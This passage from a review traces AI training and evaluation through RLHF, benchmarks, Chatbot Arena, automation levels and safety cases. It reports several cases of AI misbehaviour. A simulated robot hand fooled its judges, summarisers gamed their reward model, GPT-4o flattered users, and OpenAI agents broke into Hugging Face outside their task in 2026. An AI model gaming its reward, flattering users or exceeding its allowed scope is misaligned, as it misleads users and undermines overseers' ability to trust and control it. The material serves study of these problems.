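The summaries improved. In 61 per cent of comparisons, people preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those Reddit users had written. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Some of the advantage came from the models trained on human preferences writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65 per cent of the time. That model also summarised news articles well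 without having trained on any. Stiennon's team used larger models than Ziegler's and also changed the algorithm, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better labelling. The project took thousands of hours of labellers' time.

### InstructGPT

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do many tasks but often ignored what the user had asked for. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the method from the summary projects to try to correct this. Christiano was again a co-author, as was Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind and now co-led the team at OpenAI.

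The procedure had three steps:

1. Labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, so this was much faster than showing two at a time.
3. The team used PPO to train the model on about 31,000 more prompts, with the reward model supplying the scores.

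The prompts came partly from labellers and partly from OpenAI's customers, who wanted stories, advice, translations and much else. Judging the answers required broader skills than judging summaries, so the team screened candidates for the labelling work. It tested whether they recognised sensitive text, ranked answers as the researchers did, and wrote careful replies to delicate requests. It also asked which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to identify. The team hired about 40 contractors through Scale and the freelance site Upwork.

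These labellers agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. There is therefore no sign that screening made labellers more consistent, though it was mainly meant to find people who could spot harmful text. The second group liked the trained models about as much as the first did, which suggests that the models had not merely learned the tastes of the original 40 labellers.

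Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. Fine-tuning the largest model took less than 2 per cent as much computing as pretraining GPT-3. It made the model worse at some standard language tests, but the team reduced this loss by mixing some of the original pretraining into the PPO stage.

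Ouyang's team also compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two large collections of existing language tasks with written instructions. InstructGPT won 78 per cent of the comparisons with the FLAN version and 79 per cent of those with the T0 version. The collections favoured tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and answering questions, which made up about 18 per cent of customers' requests. Brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57 per cent. In this case, training on many narrow tasks worked less well than training on human judgements about the kinds of requests people made.

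OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It said it had used the same method as for InstructGPT, with some changes to suit conversation. In the first step, for example, trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of a dialogue.

### Answers that look right

Human approval is a reliable training signal only if the person can see how well the task was done. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, the hand learned to block the camera's view of the object, which looked like a grip from that angle, and the human judges approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to see. A wrong date in a fluent answer about medieval history is harder to catch, because the labeller may not know the correct date.

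The team could also check the Atari programs against the real game score, but text has no equivalent. If the same pool of labellers trains a summarising model and then grades it, as happened in 2019, good grades may show only that the model has learned the pool's habits. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" and published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

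Even if people judged perfectly, the reward model would only approximate their judgments, and training tends to exploit its errors. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues reported this in games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Stiennon and colleagues measured it in summaries by training a series of models to optimize the reward more and more strongly. People liked the summaries better at first, but then their opinion fell while the predicted reward kept rising, until a higher score meant a worse summary. By that stage, a model's summary of a post from a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a plea for help.

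The same team tested the reward models for weaknesses. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about three-quarters of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time. The smaller model usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added, even for a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and aren't asking for advice. The larger model mostly avoided that mistake but was more prone to error when the researchers repeated a post's title, so making reward models bigger doesn't reliably remove their flaws.

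InstructGPT had subtler faults. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspected they had caused this by telling labellers to reward humility about what one knows. InstructGPT also accepted false assumptions in questions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several possible reasons. The team attributed this to a shortage of such questions in training rather than to labellers preferring answers that agreed with them.

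Flattery is a more direct result of training on approval. People tend to like answers that praise their work or agree with their opinions, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to score agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Unlike hired labellers, who were instructed to value truth, users rate answers without such instructions and may approve of an answer because it compliments them.

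While collecting InstructGPT's training data, the team asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it reversed the order, saying that it really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness. An Atari-playing system has a single score to pursue, but with a general assistant someone has to decide which good qualities matter more when they conflict, and leaving that to the average labeller is also a decision.

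### AI judges, written principles and checkable answers

Developers have since moved much of the judging from people to machines. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says human feedback was key to training early AI assistants, but an AI now usually checks a model's actions against a model of preferences or a written document known as a "spec" or "constitution".

An AI judge is cheaper than a person and can read far more answers. Written principles are also easier to inspect than thousands of separate human choices, and a developer can revise a rule without hiring the raters again. But the judge still has to interpret the rule, and it may share the weaknesses of the model it is judging. If it learned from human preferences, it can inherit a bias toward long or flattering answers.

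Some tasks, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that must pass tests, can be checked by a program without a judge's opinion. Rewards based on these checks don't depend on whether an answer sounds convincing. The Atari experiments had a score like this, but the summary projects did not. The rewards are only as good as the checks, since code can pass a poor set of tests and still be wrong. They also cover only part of what a general assistant does. Pachocki notes that current algorithms generally improve abilities faster when they are easy to measure, so automatic checks may widen the gap between a model's skill at mathematics and its tact.

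He finds that rewarding aligned behaviour, as judged by an AI, can work very well in the average case but can be brittle, because it depends on how well the training covers the situations a model will meet. His example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but they did other things outside their task that went against the values they had learned in other settings.

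## Benchmarks, from speech recognition contests to tests of general ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Developers of general-purpose language models took over the practice from narrow AI. Much of it goes back to the 1980s, when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, organised speech recognition contests that measured one well-defined skill. Developers now use later versions of the same method to argue that a model is generally capable, but general capability is much harder to measure.

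### The common task method

In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the appeal of speech recognition to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how little information funders of AI had for judging research. For decades DARPA gave large grants to a few eminent researchers and mostly let them choose their own work. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the results. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, the managers relied partly on speakers' body language and perspiration at meetings.

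In 1985, with only a small budget for speech recognition, the programme manager Allen Sears proposed a contest. Charles Wayne, another manager at DARPA, organised the first one in 1987. The procedure, which researchers call the common task method or framework, has four steps:

1. The funder chooses a task and gives every team the same training data.
2. A referee holds back some test data until the teams have built their systems.
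3. Every team runs its system on the test data, and a program computes the score by a fixed rule.
4. The teams meet to compare results and explain their methods, then prepare for the next round.

*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) set out the rules for the first round. Texas Instruments recorded people reading sentences about naval resources. In the last week of February, the National Bureau of Standards sent test recordings to Carnegie Mellon University and the technology firm BBN. The organisers had planned to use 1,200 recordings but cut this to 100, partly because processing took so long. When visitors read sentences to the systems live, the systems processed only three to five sentences in half an hour.

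Even transcription needed a surprising number of rules. "Hong Kong" counted as one word, for example, but "Bering Strait" counted as two. The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words the person spoke. Suppose someone says ten words, and the program gets one wrong, misses another and adds an extra one. It has recognised eight of the ten words, but its word error rate is 30 per cent. In March 1987 the teams had to report the percentage of words their programs recognised correctly, but counting the extra words was optional, so a program that added many words could seem more accurate than it was.

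According to Koch and Peterson, Carnegie Mellon entered a system based on hand-written rules. BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely one sound or word is to follow another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly in 1987. Five more teams took part the next year, and BBN's approach won decisively. The second contest mattered because the first result could have been luck. With 100 test sentences, a program that gets half right has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

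The method gave DARPA a quick measure of what its money had bought. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, say that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time. Researchers took some persuading, and one complained that the testing was "like being in first grade again". But they could now change one part of a system, rerun the test and keep the change if the score improved. The linguist Kenneth Church recalled that researchers who had once updated their results twice a year could evaluate an experiment every hour. Teams also had to share their methods, so everyone could build on the winner's work. As error rates fell, programme managers set harder tasks, such as transcribing articles read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*.

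Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Koch and Peterson credit Sears with the idea, while Church and Hestness credit Wayne with restarting the funding by emphasising evaluation. Others also name Fred Jelinek of IBM. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) note in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that Bill Highleyman had already described many of the principles in his 1959 doctoral thesis on handwriting recognition, and sent his data to other researchers. DARPA's main contribution was probably its power to make people take part.

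### ImageNet and the rise of deep learning

The practice soon spread to other narrow fields, including document search, machine translation and face recognition. From 2010 to 2017, computer vision researchers held an annual contest on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Teams trained their programs on about 1.3 million of its images, and the programs then had to identify the objects in new ones.

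In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image recognition contest with an error rate more than 10 percentage points below its nearest rival's. Its design closely resembled a 1989 network's, but its builders had used graphics chips to train a far larger version, with 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. The result suggested that larger networks and more data would keep raising scores. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun later named AlexNet as the catalyst of the deep learning revolution. Hinton was not a neutral judge, since he had helped build AlexNet, but few dispute the date.

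Koch and Peterson studied the change through 45 interviews and about 90,000 papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. They searched the papers for five approaches to AI. Work on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013, while the number of papers on rival methods stayed roughly flat. Since the field was growing quickly, those methods made up a shrinking share of its papers.

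Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks prepared the way for neural networks to dominate machine learning by rewarding accuracy above everything else. Early machine learning papers often included a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it. Tables of final scores largely replaced these graphs. Neural networks needed a great deal of data and were hard to explain, but neither fault lowered their position in a table. Once neural networks had the best scores, the safest way to publish was to improve them slightly, which led to what Koch and Peterson call a "monoculture".

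The paper counts are better evidence of when the change happened than of why. Cheap graphics chips and large datasets arrived at about the same time, and both play a large part in Koch and Peterson's explanation. But some defenders of benchmarks agree that the contest mattered. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023) asked several researchers about the value of benchmarks. Andrew Gordon Wilson replied that deep learning had carried a stigma, and that the field might have taken many more years to accept it without a striking result on a test people understood. He admires researchers' willingness to change their minds on the evidence, while Koch and Peterson are more concerned with the approaches the field then neglected.

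People also began to treat ImageNet scores as signs of broader progress, though the contest measured only how well a program sorted photographs into categories. Fei-Fei Li, who started ImageNet, called large-scale object recognition the "north star" of computer vision. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) found that researchers often cited better ImageNet scores as progress towards general-purpose AI. They give the example of Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI. DeepMind did something similar in reinforcement learning when it scored one agent across many Atari games.

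### Datasets that move between tasks

A benchmark made for one narrow task often becomes the test for another. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured this using Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked 60,647 research papers to the 4,384 datasets they used. For the main comparison, they looked at 133 tasks, such as face recognition, and separated the datasets made for each task from those borrowed from other tasks.

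| Field | Share of use that went to borrowed datasets (median task) | Share of datasets made for the task itself (median task) |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Most research communities had created more datasets than they borrowed from other communities, but they used the borrowed ones more. In image generation, only 7.49 per cent of papers evaluated their programs on datasets made for that task. Many used ImageNet, which Li's team had designed for object recognition.

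Dataset use also became more concentrated. Koch and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and close to 1 if they nearly all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60, and they estimated a rise of 0.113 since 2015 after allowing for the size and age of each task. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

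Researchers have good reasons to use the same dataset, because a test becomes more useful as more people report results on it and few universities can afford to build another ImageNet. But a researcher may choose a famous dataset because reviewers recognise it, even if a smaller one fits the task better. Koch and colleagues had too little data to tell whether borrowing datasets had become more common over time. They also relied on a catalogue compiled partly by volunteers, though they found that how they cleaned it made little difference.

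### From GLUE to MMLU

Researchers in language processing tried to measure broader ability by combining several tests. GLUE, which appeared in 2018, had nine tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, and a system's overall score was its average across them. GLUE's creators presented it as a test of "general-purpose" language understanding. They reasoned that a person who knows English can use it for any task that involves English, so a program that understands the language should be able to do the same.

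Models passed GLUE's estimate of human performance in about a year. Its creators released a harder set, SuperGLUE, in 2019, and models passed its human score in early 2021. People could still easily find sentences that confused these systems. Church and Hestness had warned in 2019 that failing to find a difference between people and machines on a test does not show that there is none.

MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published in 2020, was broader still. It has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, each with four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25 per cent. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, and OpenAI reported 86.4 per cent for GPT-4 in 2023. Developers took the score as a measure of general knowledge and the ability to reason with it, and for several years featured it prominently when they released a model.

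MMLU also lacks shared training data, an important part of the common task method. DARPA gave every team the same data, so a better score was good evidence of a better method. Language model developers train on whatever text they can collect and rarely disclose all of it, so a higher MMLU score may reflect a better method, a larger computer or more textbooks in the training data.

Zachary Lipton, another of the researchers whom Goldblum and colleagues interviewed, said that for ten or fifteen years, researchers would test hundreds of models on a single language benchmark. By 2023, he said, they were testing each new general-purpose model on hundreds of benchmarks and treating each benchmark more as one measurement among many than as the goal of the work. Researchers gathered many of these tests into suites such as HELM, which measures several qualities besides accuracy.

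Averaging the results makes the ranking of models depend on the mix of tests. If a suite has equal numbers of mathematics and law tests, a model that scores 90 per cent in mathematics and 50 per cent in law has the same average as one that scores 70 per cent in both. If it has twice as many mathematics tests, the first model's average is about seven points higher. Someone has to choose the mix, and no fact about general ability determines the correct one.

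### Elo ratings and Chatbot Arena

Another way to compare general-purpose models is to let people use two of them and vote for the better answer. Organisers can turn the votes into ratings with a method that the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. The expected score of player A against player B is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the players' ratings, and a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If A is rated 1,300 and B is rated 1,200, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to the power −0.25 is about 0.56. A's expected score is therefore 1/1.56, or about 64 per cent. A lead of 200 points gives 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 per cent.

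After each game, the ratings move towards the result:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K controls the size of the rating change. If K is 32 and A wins, A gains 32 × (1 − 0.64), or about 12 points. If A loses, its rating falls by about 20 points, because the result was more surprising. The expected-score formula has the same form as the one for reward models, and a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

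Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes before learning their names. The operators began with Elo updates, the method used to rate chess players, and later fitted the ratings to all the votes at once. Chess players improve or decline, so recent games should count more, but a fixed version of a model stays much the same, so the order of the votes shouldn't matter.

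Chatbot Arena avoids some weaknesses of MMLU. It can test poems, advice and long conversations, and visitors keep supplying new prompts. But its rating measures only which answers visitors prefer on the prompts they type. They may prefer longer or more flattering answers, as labellers did in OpenAI's experiments, and many can't check whether a medical answer is correct.

A single rating also hides differences between skills. Suppose one model wins 80 per cent of votes on programming against a rival but only 40 per cent on poetry. If visitors ask about each equally often, it wins 60 per cent overall and leads by about 70 points. With the same two models but four-fifths of the prompts about poetry, it wins 48 per cent and falls slightly behind.

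### What a score can support

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a framework from psychological testing to separate a score from the conclusions people draw from it. They write the argument as:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of further assumptions, I is the conclusion, and ∧ means "and". The more ambitious the conclusion, the more assumptions it needs.

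Suppose a program correctly labels 90 per cent of the test photographs in ImageNet. To conclude that it would label about 90 per cent of similar photographs correctly, a researcher must assume that the test images are a large enough random sample of such photographs and that the developers didn't use them to build the program. Statisticians understand this step well. To conclude that the program is good at image classification in general, the researcher must also assume that ImageNet resembles other collections and that its categories capture what people mean by image classification.

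A conclusion about general ability is harder to support. Exam questions in 57 subjects can't be treated as a random sample of the tasks that make up general ability, because nobody has a list of those tasks. Exams work for people partly because a person who passes a law exam can usually do other things, such as remember a client's instructions. Melanie Mitchell, whom Goldblum and colleagues also interviewed, says tests designed for people rest on many assumptions of this kind that are untrue of machines.

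Raji and colleagues argue that the creators of general benchmarks chose tasks because the data was easy to get, with little theory of which abilities mattered. They compare these benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world and has one room for carrots and another for things found on a wall. They accept that benchmarks are useful for practical tasks. An engineer can check whether a speech test resembles the dictation that customers need, but has nothing to check a test of general "language understanding" against.

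Hawkins sees a related tension between the goal of building agents that can do any human job and the habit of testing them on small, separate tasks. In one test he proposes, which is closer to office work, a system processes documents under a job manual whose rules occasionally conflict. To pass, it must notice the conflict and ask for more information or refer the case to a manager.

Defenders reply that a benchmark can be useful without defining intelligence. Wilson says that good performance on standard tests has served as a proxy for good performance on related problems. Recht and colleagues tested part of this claim in 2019 by collecting new photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking barely changed, so the original scores overstated accuracy on new photographs but still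 reliably indicated which models were better.

That order may change when the tasks differ more. *Position* (2026) cites research on a "benchmark lottery", in which the apparent winner often depends on which test is used, and other work in which random variation between training runs was larger than the reported gains. Raji's objection is therefore strongest against sweeping claims about understanding, and weaker against the claim that one model is better than another at a familiar kind of task. Freiesleben and Zezulka take a similar middle position. They want researchers to state the conclusion they want to draw, list its assumptions, look for evidence on each, and narrow the conclusion if the evidence is weak.

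### Leaked questions and chosen results

A test loses much of its value if a system was developed with access to the answers. This happened to some extent in the first DARPA contest. The organisers took the test sentences from a set of 2,200 that BBN had written, and both teams had the whole set. Pallett admitted that some of the teams' grammars, which limited the word sequences a program would consider, had been adapted to sentences that included the test material. He also recognised that running many experiments on the same test amounted to training on it.

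Pretraining makes it far easier for test questions to leak into training data. Developers collect text from much of the web, including pages where people post and discuss these questions. They can search for exact copies and delete them, but translations and paraphrases may remain. Hawkins adds that developers sometimes create training data to target a benchmark. A model can then learn the test's format and common topics without seeing any of its questions.

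Machine learning researchers put their test data on the internet, although statisticians traditionally advised keeping such data locked away. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Wilson likewise thinks fears of overfitting to academic tests may be exaggerated. The ImageNet evidence supports both views for one kind of leakage, in which researchers try many designs and keep the ones that score well. It is less reassuring about language models, which may have been trained on the test answers.

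Writing new questions helps until those leak too. Some researchers have tried benchmarks that change continually, with people searching for questions the latest model gets wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which published it, proved that progress on such tests can stall after a few rounds. Hawkins suggests withholding a whole subject in one language from the training data, then asking the model to write a textbook on it in that language. This would test whether the model can transfer knowledge between languages, but only a developer with full control of the training data could run the test.

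Developers also have more choice about what to report than DARPA's contestants had. In 1987 both teams had to process all 100 sentences and present the results at the meeting. A company releasing a language model can pick from hundreds of benchmarks, try several ways of wording the questions, and publish the best scores.

Even a shared public ranking can allow selective reporting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each rating had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead predicts winning only about 53 per cent of votes, but it can move a model up several places when ratings are close.

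Singh's team also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received less than a third between them. A developer can use this data to learn what visitors ask and like. Several members of the team worked for Cohere, which competes with both companies. The operators of Chatbot Arena disputed parts of the analysis and said any developer could ask to test models before release. New votes after a release should gradually remove an advantage that came from luck, but not one that came from tuning a model to visitors' tastes, since the new voters probably share those tastes.

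People who choose models already treat scores with some caution. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks, or decided against using them, in research, policy or product development. The academics generally found public benchmarks adequate for tracking research progress. Those working on products and policy often found them inadequate, and some had built tests that better matched their own use. They might reject a model because of a low score, but they rarely deployed one because of a high score alone.

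## Levels and safety cases taken from automated driving

A good benchmark score does not show that a system is ready for use. Developers of self-driving cars had to deal with this before developers of general AI did, because a car that fails can kill someone. Developers of general AI later adopted two of their tools, a numbered scale of automation and the safety case. The scale came fairly directly from driving. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases began in nuclear power and reached AI by several routes, only one of them through cars.

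### The six levels of driving automation

The engineering society SAE International first issued its scale in January 2014. The version in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE revised with the standards body ISO, has six levels:

| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or briefly intervenes | Drives |
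| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, ready to take over at any time |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | High automation | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Never has to take over in those conditions |
| 5 | Full automation | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Never has to take over |

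The biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a level 2 system that steers and controls speed in a motorway traffic jam while the driver keeps watching. At level 3, the system does all the driving while it is switched on.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, aimed for level 4. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), early tests of systems that relied on a person to step in convinced the company that it was safer to build one that didn't.

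The levels describe who does which part of the driving, and where, but not how well they do it. A shuttle that drives itself around one campus is at level 4 even if it crashes more often than a level 2 car with an attentive driver.

### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) hoped that the scale they proposed in *Levels of AGI* would be useful "in an analogous way to the levels of autonomous driving". They wanted people to discuss progress towards AGI in steps instead of arguing about a single endpoint. The scale has two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

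| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
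| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

To be rated at a given level, a general system has to perform at that level on most tasks. In September 2023 the team judged that ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the competent level. It was still at the emerging level for most tasks, including mathematics, so the team rated it "emerging AGI".

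The two scales measure different things. A carmaker can largely settle a car's level by deciding what the driver must do and where the system will work. Finding out whether a model does better than half of skilled adults on most tasks requires testing, and Morris's team did not propose a test. They left open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high.

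A separate scale in the same paper, closer to SAE's, has six levels of autonomy that describe how people and an AI system divide the work. At level 1 the system is a tool, such as a grammar checker. At levels 2 to 4 it is a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, and at level 5 it is an agent that works by itself. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one. *Position*, a later version of the paper, notes that even the owner of a level 5 car might turn the automation off to teach someone to drive.

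SAE has a committee that revises its scale, but Levels of AGI has no equivalent. Levels of AGI has already renamed its level 4 "Exceptional". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that there is no set procedure for changing the levels or choosing tests, and that both remain tied to the institution that wrote them. A company that decides what counts as AGI while trying to build it has a conflict of interest.

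*Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) also borrows the format, proposing five levels for robots, from one that does a single task to an all-purpose household and workplace machine. It cites both the driving levels and Morris's. Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels, which match safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities, on the biosafety levels used by laboratories that handle germs rather than the driving levels.

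### How many miles without a death?

None of these scales shows whether a system is safe. The obvious way to find out is to run it and count the failures. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how much driving this would take.

Suppose the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile is F. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below F, testers need enough miles to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

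(1 − F)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny. It also gives the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after n miles with no failures, which is about 3/n.

In the United States, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without killing anyone, but that record was still compatible with a death rate more than 200 times the human one.

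Kalra and Paddock also calculated that the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before anyone could measure their death rate to within 20 per cent, assuming it was the same as human drivers'. That would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles could be enough to show that a fleet causes no more of them than human drivers do.

The argument predates self-driving cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that the work did not mention two aerospace predecessors from almost 25 years earlier.

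The formula assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the cars will drive later and that the system stays the same, so strictly speaking, each software change restarts the count of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone and would also need other kinds of evidence. A safety case is a way to combine that evidence with the test-driving results.

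### Safety cases, from reactors to robotaxis

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Companies in many industries had traditionally shown that a product was safe by following design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because a company could follow the rules without examining the safety of its whole system. With a safety case, the developer must argue that the system is safe, and reviewers assume it is unsafe until the argument convinces them. Nuclear regulators, for example, must approve a safety case before they license a plant. Practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way.

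The practice later spread to aerospace, defence and cars. In April 2020 the standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, the car industry's first standard devoted to fully autonomous vehicles. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* says the standard's 281 pages cover the quality of a company's safety argument and do not prescribe a test. "We're not standardizing the product," said Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. UL 4600 does require some specific documents, such as a log of hazards.

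*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo builds its safety case, whose main claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo divides hazards into three kinds: those in the car's design, such as a blind spot between sensors; those in its driving, such as passing too close to a cyclist; and those in running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car. It then sets measurable limits for each. The limits for driving have to cover both minor and severe harm, conflicts started by the car and by others, and driving with both working and faulty parts.

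The safety case covers Waymo's driverless taxi service, including dispatch and roadside help. It does not cover the company's goods deliveries, even though they used the same driving software, because a different use needs its own argument.

A company that writes its own safety case may be tempted to include only the favourable evidence. Waymo published its method partly to address this concern but did not publish the case itself, so outsiders could not check how it had weighed the evidence. Waymo (2025) later described twelve criteria for deciding whether a system is ready and acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on how to make such a case.

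### The parts of one AI safety case

Safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, attracted wide interest in 2024. That year the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, began a research programme on them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies. In September 2026 Pachocki called for developers to build safety cases step by step as models become more capable.

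Most proposals cite nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars together, so they are weak evidence of a debt to driving in particular. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, provide better evidence. They say that templates made mainly for autonomous vehicles influenced how they structured their own. Theirs is for arguing that a model is not capable enough to add much to the risk of cyberattacks:

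1. **Objective.** The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template sets no numerical limit, because developers cannot yet estimate such risks reliably.
2. **Risk models.** The developer describes who might attack what, and how. For example, the model might enable someone without technical skills to break into critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity. The developer starts with the easiest attacks, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
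3. **Proxy tasks.** The developer replaces the real attack with exercises, such as "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into practice systems.
4. **Evaluation.** The developer tests the model on these exercises, either by itself or with a person using it, and compares the results with what an apprentice can do.

Each step depends on a further claim that needs its own evidence, such as that the list of attacks is complete or that the exercises resemble real break-ins. The template also has a place for "defeaters", reasons a claim could be false despite the evidence. Nobody can list kinds of attack that have never happened, so the developer has to promise to monitor the model after release and revise the case if something new appears.

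This argument works only while models are bad at hacking. By September 2026, Pachocki was describing models as "becoming superhuman" at breaking into computer systems. The developer of such a model has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues had expected this, and warned that no well-established methods could support those arguments.

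### Systems without fixed operating conditions

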